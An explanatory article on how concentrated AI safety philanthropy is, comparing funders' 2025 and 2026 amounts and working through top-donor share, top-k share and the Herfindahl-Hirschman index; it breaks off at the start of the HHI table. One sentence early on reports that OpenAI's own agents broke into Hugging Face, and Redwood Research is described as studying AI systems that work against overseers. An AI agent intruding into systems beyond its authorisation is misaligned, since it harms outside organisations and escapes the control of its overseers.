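# Measuring how concentrated the funding of AI safety research is: top-donor share, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the effective number of funders

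## Who pays for AI safety research, and what a concentration index measures

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Philanthropy pays for a good part of it. A concentration index is a single number that measures how much a total, here the yearly giving to this field, depends on a few of its parts. Economists use these indices to measure how much a few firms dominate a market, but the same calculation works on any list of names and amounts. The list of AI safety funders is short, and one funder gives far more than any other.

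Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are probably the field's largest donor. In an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna described the range of work being funded. Some of the money goes to finding out what the newest systems can do, such as whether they are capable of cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Some goes to technical and political safeguards, and some to training people to do the work.

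AI companies and governments fund safety work too, but many of the organizations in the field are nonprofits that depend largely on grants. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest grantmaker in the field, attributes the funding gap to incentives, since a company that advances AI capabilities is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne mostly by others. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to stay safe even when an AI system is working against its overseers. OpenAI called it in after OpenAI's own agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, has raised $71 million in total, more than a third of it from a single Coefficient grant of $25.6 million.

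### Donors, grantmakers and pooled funds

For most of these grants, more than one person or organization could be counted as the funder. A *donor* is the person or organization the money originally belonged to. A *grantmaker* chooses or recommends grants, using its own money or other people's. A *pooled fund* collects money from several donors and spends it through one process.

The donors Tuna and Moskovitz founded Good Ventures, their foundation, in 2011. In *Our Story*, they put its giving so far at more than $5 billion across all causes. Good Ventures has no staff, and the people who find and assess grants work at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind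 Our New Name* (2025) describes the organization as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. The two organizations are separate, though Tuna chairs one of them and co-founded both.

When it changed its name, Coefficient also turned its programs into funds that other donors can join. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Those figures cover every cause it works on, from malaria to farm animals. Outside donors had earlier given more than $300 million on its recommendation, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this went to global health. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore probably provide a larger share of Coefficient's AI safety money than of its total giving.

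Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, in its edition of 1 November 2026, puts the field's main sources of money side by side, one to a row. (Manifund is a grantmaking platform and has a row of its own.) *Funder* is a convenient neutral word for whatever stands on such a row, since the rows are quite different kinds of thing:

| Funder | Whose money | Who chooses or recommends the grants |
|---|---|---|
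| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | Its own staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's own; it holds a large stake in OpenAI | A small team of its own |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major philanthropists it advises, and donors to its funds | Its own advisers and fund staff |
| Astralis Foundation | Well over a dozen donors in several countries | Its own team |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Moskovitz joined him in 2026 | Part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026 |
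| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several smaller contributors | Part-time evaluators, fifteen so far |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | About one full-time person |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Its own staff |

Smaller or more specialized funders include Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

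Three of these rows include money from Moskovitz. His share of SFF's main 2026 round was $29.03 million, and Tallinn's was $34.10 million. Counting the funders listed therefore gives a different number from counting the donors behind them, even before any index is calculated.

### Why concentration became a question

On 2 October 2025 the largest grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* states that the organization and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It gives reasons for wanting other funders but doesn't give a percentage for that share.

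One reason was that Coefficient had its own blind spots. It conceded that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. AISTOF, a much smaller fund, was already making independent grants in that area, and Coefficient was catching up. If Coefficient had been the only funder, no one else could have acted sooner.

Good Ventures also declines to make some grants that Coefficient's staff think well of. The essay's example is grants to conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Money from the wrong source is also worth less to policy groups, because who funds them affects how others receive their message. A right-of-center organization benefits from having recognizably right-of-center backers, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones.

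Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want no more than a minority of their income to come from one source, so raising money elsewhere lets them accept more from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match. A group that limits Good Ventures to half of its budget can accept at most one dollar from it for each dollar raised elsewhere. GiveWell limits support from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20 percent of its operating expenses, so it can accept only 25 cents from them for each outside dollar.

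Coefficient's remaining reason was that the field has too little money overall. It estimated that philanthropy for climate risk, at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. This is an argument for more money, not for more funders. Good Ventures could address the shortage alone by doubling its giving, which would make the field more concentrated.

The essay also appeals to donors, inviting anyone who gives $250,000 a year or more to get in touch. That is a reason for caution about its claim that Coefficient can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, especially since it shows no calculation for the range. The essay's admission of slowness is better evidence because it doesn't benefit the writer.

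The organization is still growing. Manifund estimates that the organization gave the field $409 million in 2025 and expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. He was talking about new AI wealth entering philanthropy in general. Whether his remark will hold for AI safety depends on how fast the other funders grow.

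### From a list of funders to one number

Every index is calculated from funders' *shares*, where a funder's share is the amount it gives divided by the total for the period. If four funders give 60, 20, 10 and 10, the total is 100 and their shares are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10.

Four shares must add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth. An index reduces those three free numbers to one, so many different lists of shares have the same index value, and readers can't recover the list from the value alone. Each index discards different information, as shown by a second toy field in which three funders give 50, 40 and 10.

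| Index | What it is | Field of 60, 20, 10, 10 | Field of 50, 40, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-donor share | The share of the largest funder on the list | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Top-k share (here k = 3) | The combined share of the k largest funders | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) | The sum of the squared shares, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Effective number of funders | 1 divided by the HHI: how many equal-sized funders would give the same HHI | 2.4 | 2.4 |

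The first field is more concentrated by top-donor share, but the second is more concentrated by top-three share. They tie on the HHI, and therefore on the effective number of funders, which is calculated from it. The rankings in the table differ because "more concentrated" is too loose a phrase to determine which field should rank higher, so anyone who chooses an index is also deciding that, knowingly or not.

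### Three questions behind one number

People who quote a concentration figure for AI safety funding usually want to know how exposed the field is if one funder leaves, how many independent judgements determine where the money goes, or how equal the funders are. Funding can be concentrated in one of these senses but not in another.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost roughly $32 million a year in grants, according to an estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that also supports AI safety. The top-donor share partly measures the risk of such a loss. In the first toy field, 60 percent of the money disappears if the largest funder stops and nobody steps in. But the share is calculated for a single row, and the loss often comes from the departure of a donor, who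 may fund several rows or only part of one. If the same donor funds the rows of 60 and 20, that donor's departure removes 80 percent of the money. If the row of 60 is a pooled fund with a dozen equal donors, the departure of any one of them removes 5 percent.

The HHI also doesn't measure the risk that funders lose money at the same time. Four funders who give equal amounts have an HHI of 0.25, the lowest possible for four funders, but if they all hold the same stock, a single crash hits the whole field. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, asks what would happen to the field's money if the leading AI companies lost most of their value. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, though he gives no figures, and he also lists the OpenAI Foundation and the employees of AI companies as exposed. One person whose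 comments Chen collected replied that a crash may not matter much, because funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled.

One complaint about a dominant funder is that it leaves too few independent judgements about what to fund. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay from July 2026, compares this to economists' complaint about monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The comparison is strongest for causes such as farm animal welfare, where Coefficient is the main or only funder; the essay acknowledges that AI safety has several others. But one funder's judgement can still have a very large effect. In early 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team concluded that a shortage of money and talent, rather than of good research ideas, was now holding the field back. Coefficient's giving to technical work rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The increase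 of $111 million is almost twice the $60 million that Manifund records for Longview, the second-largest funder on its list for 2025.

The number of rows is a poor measure of how many people judge grants, though. SFF had one donor in 2025, but it gathers recommendations from a panel, and about 40 other people each have a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000 for faster grants. AISTOF has several donors, but about one person chooses its grants. Some people also have roles at more than one organization. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' program on trustworthy AI, and Lowe Lundin, the head of the Transformative AI Fund, is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. None of this affects the four indices, which are calculated only from amounts.

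Equality is the narrowest of the three questions and the easiest to mistake for the others. Two funders who give 50 each are perfectly equal, but the field loses half its money if either one stops. In a field of twenty funders where one gives 24 and the other nineteen give 4 each, the largest gives six times as much as any other, but the field would lose less than a quarter of its money if that funder stopped. The HHI is 0.50 in the equal field and about 0.09 in the unequal one because it depends on the number of funders as well as their relative sizes, so it is a misleading guide to equality alone. Grantees also have little obvious reason to care about equality for its own sake. The European policy group in Coefficient's essay, for example, needs a backer whom Europeans will recognize as one of their own, and a fairly small one may do.

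## Building the table of funders and amounts

Any of these indices takes a minute to calculate once someone has a list of funders and amounts. Making the list takes far longer, and two careful people can easily end up with different ones. The edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that Manifund updated on 1 November 2026 gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Origin of the 2025 figure | Expected 2026 | Origin of the 2026 figure |
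|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | Public grant lists of two funds | 1,000 | Its own stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | No grants yet | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | A staff member's post | 200 | Hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | A page on the Effective Altruism Forum | 100 | Upper limit on its grants page |
| Astralis Foundation | – | No figure | 100 | Job posting |
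| SFF | 35 | Published recommendations | 64 | Published recommendations, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | Launched in 2026 | 45 | Forecast on its own site |
| AISTOF | 15 | Manifund's estimate | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | Announcement of a grant program | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | Less than $10,000, entered as zero | 11 | Extrapolation from ten months |
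| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | No figure | 10 | Estimate from a pledge over several years |
| Manifund | 6 | Its own records | 8 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund (in 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | Public grants database | 4 | Money left in the old fund |
| **Total** | **566.2** | | **1,852** | |

Manifund writes the Bulletin for people who want a grant, a place to donate or a job in grantmaking, and it warns that the numbers are often "best guesses". The 2025 and 2026 columns also rest on very different evidence. Four of the 2025 rows (Coefficient, SFF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund) are based on lists of individual grants or recommendations, and together they make up $451.2 million, or 80 percent of the total. For 2026, only the SFF, BlueDot and Manifund rows are based on such lists. They total $83 million, less than 5 percent of the 2026 total, and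 part of that is extrapolated.

Most of the 2026 column consists of funders' own plans, and their wording varies. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million. Longview described $200 million as an aim on its hiring page. Astralis wrote that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million, which could mean money raised or money granted, and that it planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Manifund enters all of these at face value.

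BlueDot had given about $9.14 million in 2026 by 1 November. A simple extrapolation from the average rate over those ten months gives about $11 million for the year, but BlueDot's giving is speeding up. It opened its larger grant program only in May, and its two programs added $1.18 million in the 17 days before 1 November. At that pace, it would finish the year above $13 million.

Outsiders can't check every row. For AISTOF's $40 million, Manifund cites only private communication. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate that starts from a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November, the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants.

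### Trace, a larger alternative

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database of individual grants. The launch post, *Announcing Trace*, reported $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, 700 funders and 1,800 recipients. By 1 November the database had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Manifund (2026) lists 25 sources for it, but Lightcone Commons and one other were still only planned in late August. The others include the grant pages of Coefficient, SFF and Longview, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website, disclosures by recipients, and Form 990s, the tax returns that American nonprofits file.

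Trace can help with questions that a two-year table can't answer, such as how concentrated the field was in 2019, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Where a funder publishes no grants, Manifund enters a lump sum and marks it as an estimate. Trace lists $47 million from AISTOF, but individual grants account for only 9 percent of that. Its figure for AISTOF's giving in 2026 is $25 million, while the Bulletin's is $40 million.

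Trace includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes, which came with the records of Coefficient and EA Funds, the organization that ran the Long-Term Future Fund. Selecting only the AI safety grants also means relying on Trace's cause labels. An AI system assigned most of them, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

### What a row stands for

The simplest unit is the named funder, but the people behind a name can change from year to year. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million, with Jaan Tallinn as the only donor, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF again named only Tallinn when it invited applications for 2026, and it estimated that all the year's rounds would total $20–40 million. Dustin Moskovitz then joined as a donor, and the main round alone came to $63.13 million.

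Tallinn gave slightly less than the year before, so Moskovitz's $29.03 million accounts for the whole increase. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient, and moving this money from the SFF row to the Coefficient row would raise the HHI a little.

The public figures don't allow a complete table of donors, which would be more useful to someone worried about a donor leaving. Manifund doesn't break down Longview's $60 million or Astralis's pooled money by donor. Splitting only the rows whose donors are public would count Moskovitz individually but all of Longview's clients as one funder. It's cleaner to keep Manifund's rows and give a regrouped version separately.

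### Money that appears twice

Double counting happens when one funder passes money through another and both rows include it. Two rows can include money from the same donor without double counting. For example, Tallinn's money for SFF and his money for Lightcone Commons can be separate gifts.

Lightcone Commons is the row where this is hardest to rule out, because foundations and funds can join it as well as individuals. If several of them want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. At its launch in July 2026, Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, gave a tentative list of backers for the first round:

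- Tallinn, $10 million, on condition that others gave as much
- Moskovitz, about $5 million
- two anonymous donors, at least $3 million and $2 million
- the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, about $2 million each
- two other individuals, about $300,000 together

The two funds' amounts add up to roughly $24 million. The site now lists an expected total of about $45 million for the round, but it gives amounts only for those two funds. Nearly half of the row therefore has no published backer, and it's impossible to tell how much of that money is already counted in other rows.

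The Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million is a clearer case. The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, which appears to be the $4 million in its successor's row, rounded up. Roughly $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The rest was seed money for the successor, which hadn't published any grants by November. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as separate, with a new team, so the table's last row combines two different funders.

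Other rows also overlap, but by smaller amounts. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, about 30 percent of the money Manifund moved that year. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants.

Manifund expects the overlaps to make little difference to the big picture, and that seems right for the total. If other rows already include all of Lightcone Commons' $45 million and all of BlueDot's $11 million, and Coefficient's billion also covers the money Moskovitz gave through SFF, the overlap is about $88 million, less than 5 percent of the 2026 total. That figure includes the $2.77 million that AISTOF had given through Manifund in 2026 by November. The overlap would matter much more for a count of funders, because the Lightcone Commons and BlueDot rows would disappear.

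Subtracting an overlap also means deciding which funder's total to reduce. An earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund round ran at the same time as another program, Lightspeed Grants. The fund credited the shared money to Lightspeed when it totaled recommendations, and to itself or its sister company when it totaled distributions. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different tables.

### Which grants count as AI safety

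Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 is $409.3 million, the sum of the $324.3 million publicly listed for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the $85.0 million publicly listed for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. But its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organizations).

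The other $58 million may not all have gone to other causes, because the two figures may not cover the same grants. The $351 million is more than the total of the AI fund's public list, so at least $27 million of it must come from the second fund or from grants that Coefficient hasn't listed. The second fund supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, but advanced AI is one of its two main subjects. Coefficient also funds AI policy, which its description of the $351 million doesn't mention.

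Using $351 million instead of $409 million in Coefficient Giving's row lowers the 2025 total to $508.2 million. The smaller figure is better for comparing years because it covers the same three kinds of work to which Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its giving would grow about 2.8 times from $351 million, compared with 2.4 times from $409 million. Manifund describes the $1 billion more loosely, as money for catastrophic risks. That category would normally include biosecurity, for which Coefficient reports more than $150 million of separate grants so far this year.

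Manifund tries to count only AI safety work but doesn't always succeed. It counts $60 million for Longview in 2025, when Longview directed more than $75 million across all causes. But the $100 million for Macroscopic in 2026 covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. SFF's 2025 list includes $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, and $30,000 for a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

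### Blank rows and missing rows

A dash in the table means that Manifund has no figure, but leaving the row out of a calculation has the same effect as entering zero. Any index for 2025 therefore counts Astralis as having given nothing that year, which is probably false. Astralis says it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million of that fell in 2025, the year's total would be about $596 million and Astralis would tie with Macroscopic for fourth place. The foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund has supported grantees since 2023, so it probably also gave money that the table doesn't show.

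Other funders have no row in the table. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025, more than Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund gave, but Manifund mentions it only among the funders it left out. Manifund also left out the chipmaker Nvidia, which has promised computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. Anyone who adds Nvidia has to decide whether to count computing time as money and whether to accept the company's valuation.

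### Revisions and forecasts

Figures for a finished year can still change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. The $12 million difference is twice what Manifund gave in 2025. Manifund suspects that Coefficient moved some grants to another date or category.

Public lists can also lag far behind commitments. By mid-October, the same two Coefficient funds listed $286.9 million for 2026, although Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The lists didn't include Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution. Because of this lag, Manifund uses Coefficient's stated plan for 2026. The lag is also a reason to expect that the $409 million for 2025 is incomplete.

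Some revisions come from a change of method. In a summer edition of the Bulletin, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview in 2026. It got this figure by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition instead uses Longview's stated aim of $200 million. If the website was right, Longview had already moved $177 million by June, so the new figure may be too low. Manifund also raised its estimate for SFF from $30 million to $64 million after SFF's main round ended. A table that combines rows from different editions would therefore not match any that Manifund published.

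Even the 2025 column includes some money that had not reached grantees. When SFF announced its $34.33 million, it had paid out only $6.15 million. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if outside donors give enough to the same organization. Coefficient's own totals count commitments, so a grant can be counted in a different year from the one in which it is paid.

The 2026 column is still much less certain than the 2025 column, because most of 2025 has happened and most of the 2026 figures are forecasts. The forecast errors may not cancel out, because Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion, while Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum and Astralis's is a target. If Coefficient exceeds its figure and the others fall short, the field will be more concentrated in 2026 than the table suggests. The uncertainty about Longview could have the opposite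 effect.

### What to write beside a table

Anyone who publishes such a table should write beside it where and when the figures come from, what a row stands for, which causes it covers, whether the sums are promises, payments or forecasts, and how it treats overlaps and blanks. For the table above, a short note is enough:

> The amounts are in $ million and come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, edition of 1 November 2026. The rows are as Manifund lists them, with SFF's two donors together. Coefficient's 2025 figure is the sum of two public fund lists and may include some work outside AI safety. The 2025 figures are mostly published grants and recommendations, while the 2026 figures are mostly forecasts. The figures still include overlaps. Astralis and GTR have no 2025 figure and count as zero for that year.

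## Computing the top-donor share and the top-k share

The top-donor share is the largest row of the table divided by the total. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of the $566.2 million that the table shows for 2025, so its share was 72 percent. For 2026, Manifund expects it to give $1,000 million of $1,852 million, or 54 percent.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest rows divided by the total. If s₁ is the largest share, s₂ the second largest and so on, this equals s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ. The top-donor share is the case where k is 1.

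| Largest funders counted | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top-donor share) | 72.2% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 97.1% |

A top-k share depends on ranks, so the funders it covers can change from year to year. The three largest funders in 2025 were Coefficient, Longview and SFF. In the 2026 forecast, the OpenAI Foundation enters in second place and SFF drops to sixth, even though SFF's giving nearly doubles. The combined share of the original three falls from 89 percent to 68 percent, a much larger drop than in the top-three share.

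Most of the fall in the top-donor share comes from new rows too. Five rows had a zero or a blank in 2025, and they make up $416 million of the 2026 total. Among the other eight rows, Coefficient's share falls only from 72 percent to 70 percent. Anyone who takes Coefficient's 54 percent share in 2026 as a sign that the field is diversifying is relying heavily on Manifund's $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation. Without that row, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62 percent.

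### The loss if the largest funder leaves

The top-donor share is the fraction of funding the field would lose if its largest funder stopped giving and nobody replaced it. Without Coefficient, the field would have had $157.2 million in 2025, and the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep total funding the same. In 2026 they would have to give 2.2 times as much.

The amount that would be lost if the top donor withdrew can grow even as that donor's share falls. Here it grows from $409 million to $1 billion. If the forecasts hold, the other funders will give $852 million in 2026, more than the whole field received in 2025. But organizations that had already hired people based on the larger total would still be short of money without the top donor.

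The actual loss could also be larger than the share, because some gifts depend on others. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other donors gave as much. Coefficient also helps fund BlueDot, which has its own row.

The top-donor share doesn't depend on how the rest of the money is divided. Suppose the largest funder gives 54 percent in each of two fields. In the first, one other funder gives the remaining 46 percent, and in the second, forty small funders give 1.15 percent each. If the largest funder leaves the first field, a group that the remaining funder has turned down has no one else to ask. If it leaves the second, the group still has forty funders to ask, though probably none that could support a large organization alone. The 2026 forecast is between these two cases, since without Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation would provide 29 percent of the remaining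 money.

### The split within the top k

The top-three share does distinguish those two fields, at 100 percent for the first and 56 percent for the second. But it has a similar weakness, because it doesn't depend on how the top three divide their money. It is 89 percent whether the three largest funders give 70, 10 and 9 percent of the total or 30, 30 and 29 percent.

If the largest funder leaves, the first of these fields loses 70 percent of its money and the second loses 30 percent. A group that the largest funder rejects is also much better off in the second field, where two other funders have as much to give. AI safety in 2025 was very close to the first field, with shares of 72, 11 and 6 percent, but the top-three share alone does not show this.

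### The k-firm concentration ratio

Economists call the top-k share the k-firm concentration ratio and have long used it to describe how far a few companies dominate an industry. *Measures of Concentration* (Rosenbluth, 1955) reviewed the indices then in use. A 1939 American government report had used the share of the four or eight largest firms in each industry, while British statisticians used the share of the largest three. The concentration ratio and the HHI are still the two most widely used indices, according to *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity* (Kvålseth, 2022).

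The ratio is appealing partly because it needs little data. As Rosenbluth pointed out, an economist can estimate an industry's total output accurately from a sample, without counting its smallest firms. Secrecy laws also prevent statistical offices from publishing figures for single firms, so they publish figures for groups of firms (du Pisanie, 2013, *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*).

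There is also a theoretical argument for the ratio. In *Measures of Competition and Concentration in the Banking Industry*, Bikker and Haaf (2002) report that its supporters believe the number of small firms hardly affects how a market behaves when a few large firms dominate it. Critics reply that small competitors can force the large ones to compete. The critics' argument applies better to AI safety, where AISTOF gave less than 3 percent of the 2025 total but was funding technical research while Coefficient was still catching up.

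The standard objection is that the ratio misses too many changes. Hall and Tideman (1967), in a paper also called *Measures of Concentration*, proposed properties that any measure of concentration should have and found that the ratio fell short of them. Hannah and Kay later drew up a similar list, which Latreille and Mackley turned into exercises for students in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*. One item is that an index should rise when sales move from a smaller firm to a larger one. In one exercise, five firms have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of sales, and the smallest then loses half of its sales to the fourth largest, but the top-three share stays at 85 percent.

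A concentration index should also rise when two firms merge. If Schmidt Sciences had taken over AISTOF's $15 million in 2025, their combined funding would have been $25 million, still too small for the top three. The top-donor share and the top-three share would both have stayed the same, although the field would have lost an independent funder.

Du Pisanie concludes that economists should disregard or rework studies that rely on concentration ratios, which seems too strict. If one field has a larger top-k share than another for every k, comparing them at any single k will either rank them correctly or show a tie. Hall and Tideman found that in practice the ratio gave results not very different from the HHI. The problem is more serious when the ranking depends on k.

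### How the choice of k can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, one funder gives 60 percent of the total in the first year, another gives 10 percent and six more give 5 percent each. By the second year, a new large funder has arrived and most of the small ones have closed, leaving four funders that give 45, 35, 10 and 10 percent.

| Largest funders counted | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
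| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |

From year 1 to year 2, the field became less concentrated by top-donor share but more concentrated by top-three share. A concentration curve shows why. It plots the combined share of the k largest funders against k, so each top-k share is the height of the curve at one point. The curve for year 1 starts higher but climbs more slowly, and the curve for year 2 crosses it between the first funder and the second. Which year ranks as more concentrated therefore depends on which side of the crossing k falls.

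Rosenbluth observed that when two curves cross, the ordinary idea of concentration is too vague to settle which industry is more concentrated. In his example, from American industry in 1947, the largest carmaker had a larger share of its industry's fixed assets than the largest cigarette company had, but the top three cigarette companies had a larger share than the top three carmakers. Bikker and Haaf's figures for banks in 1997 show a larger reversal. The three largest banks held 72 percent of bank assets in Switzerland and 54 percent in Canada, but the ten largest held 82 percent in Switzerland and 94 percent in Canada.

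Such reversals aren't the norm. Rosenbluth ranked 26 industries that differed a great deal, first by the share of the largest firm and then by the share of the largest three. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings agreed less when the differences were small changes within one industry. For steel-ingot capacity, ranking years between 1904 and 1948 by four-firm and eight-firm share gave a correlation of only 0.53. People who follow AI safety funding usually want to compare one year with the next, so the steel result is probably the better guide.

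Bikker and Haaf note that there is no rule for choosing k. For philanthropy, it is probably best to base the choice on the event people are worried about. If they fear that one funder will leave, k should be 1. If they fear that several will lose money together, there may be no right value of k, because the exposed funders aren't necessarily the largest. Chen suspected that a fall in AI company valuations would hit Moskovitz, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation. The rows for Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and SFF make up 71 percent of the 2026 total. The top-three share is 78 percent, but it includes Longview instead of SFF.

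A large k is a poor choice for such a short list. The top-k share of n funders is lowest when they all give the same amount, and it then equals k divided by n. The top-five share therefore cannot be below 62.5 percent for the eight funders that have amounts for 2025, but it could be as low as 38 percent for the thirteen in 2026. Part of any fall in the top-five share between those years may come from the longer list.

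Another approach is to fix the share and count the fewest funders needed to reach it. The encyclopedia article *Industrial Concentration* calls this an occupancy count. Reaching 80 percent of the money took two funders in 2025 and takes four in 2026. The count doesn't require choosing k, but it depends on the percentage chosen. At 75 percent, the 2026 count would be three.

In the current AI safety table, the choice of k doesn't change which year looks more concentrated. The 2025 curve is above the 2026 curve until both reach 100 percent, so the field looks more concentrated in 2025 whether one counts the largest funder, the largest three or the largest five.

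### Money missing from the total

A funder's share is its giving divided by total funding, so leaving out unrecorded gifts overstates the share of every recorded funder. Economists have the same problem when official statistics cover domestic producers but leave out imports. If small donors gave another $100 million in unrecorded gifts in 2025, the total would be $666.2 million and Coefficient's share would fall from 72 percent to 61 percent. The HHI would fall by a larger proportion, because it squares the shares.

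Other changes to the table have different effects:

| Change to the table | Top-donor share |
|---|---|
| 2025, no change | 72.2% |
| 2025, adding $100 million in small gifts | 61.4% |
| 2025, adding $30 million for Astralis and $7.08 million for the Future of Life Institute | 67.8% |
| 2025, counting only $351 million for Coefficient | 69.1% |
| 2025, adding $100 million in unlisted Coefficient grants | 76.4% |
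| 2026, no change | 54.0% |
| 2026, removing up to $88 million of overlaps from the smaller rows | 56.7% |

The $100 million in small gifts is an illustration and may be too high. Manifund lists some funders that it left out of the table, but the ones with usable figures are small. They include the Future of Life Institute and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which runs a fund that started with just over $10 million and spent most of it across 2024 and 2025. Together with Astralis's possible $30 million, these come to less than $50 million. Gifts from individuals are harder to rule out, because a person who gives directly to a research group may never publish the amount.

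Missing money can also come from the largest funder, and counting it would raise that funder's share. Manifund doesn't know how much Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 through unpublished grants, so the true share could be higher or lower than 72 percent.

These shares also depend on how broadly the field is defined. Rosenbluth warned that the more broadly an economist defines an industry, the more firms it will contain and the less concentrated it will look. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" work covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. A narrow definition of AI safety would exclude part of the Foundation's $250 million and raise Coefficient's share for 2026.

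Missing gifts can change which year looks more concentrated. With another $100 million in small gifts in 2025 and none in 2026, the top-three share for 2025 would be 76 percent, below the 78 percent for 2026. The top-donor share would still be higher in 2025, so the two curves would now cross. It would take about $78 million in missing small gifts in 2025 to reverse the ranking by top-three share, and about $191 million to reverse it by top-donor share.

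## Computing the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares, uses every row of the table, so nobody has to choose a k:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one funder gives everything, the HHI is 1. If n funders give equal amounts, the HHI is n × (1/n)², or 1/n, the lowest possible value for n funders. Because equal shares give 1/n, the reciprocal of the HHI works as an effective number of funders.

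| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 0.7224 | 0.5218 |
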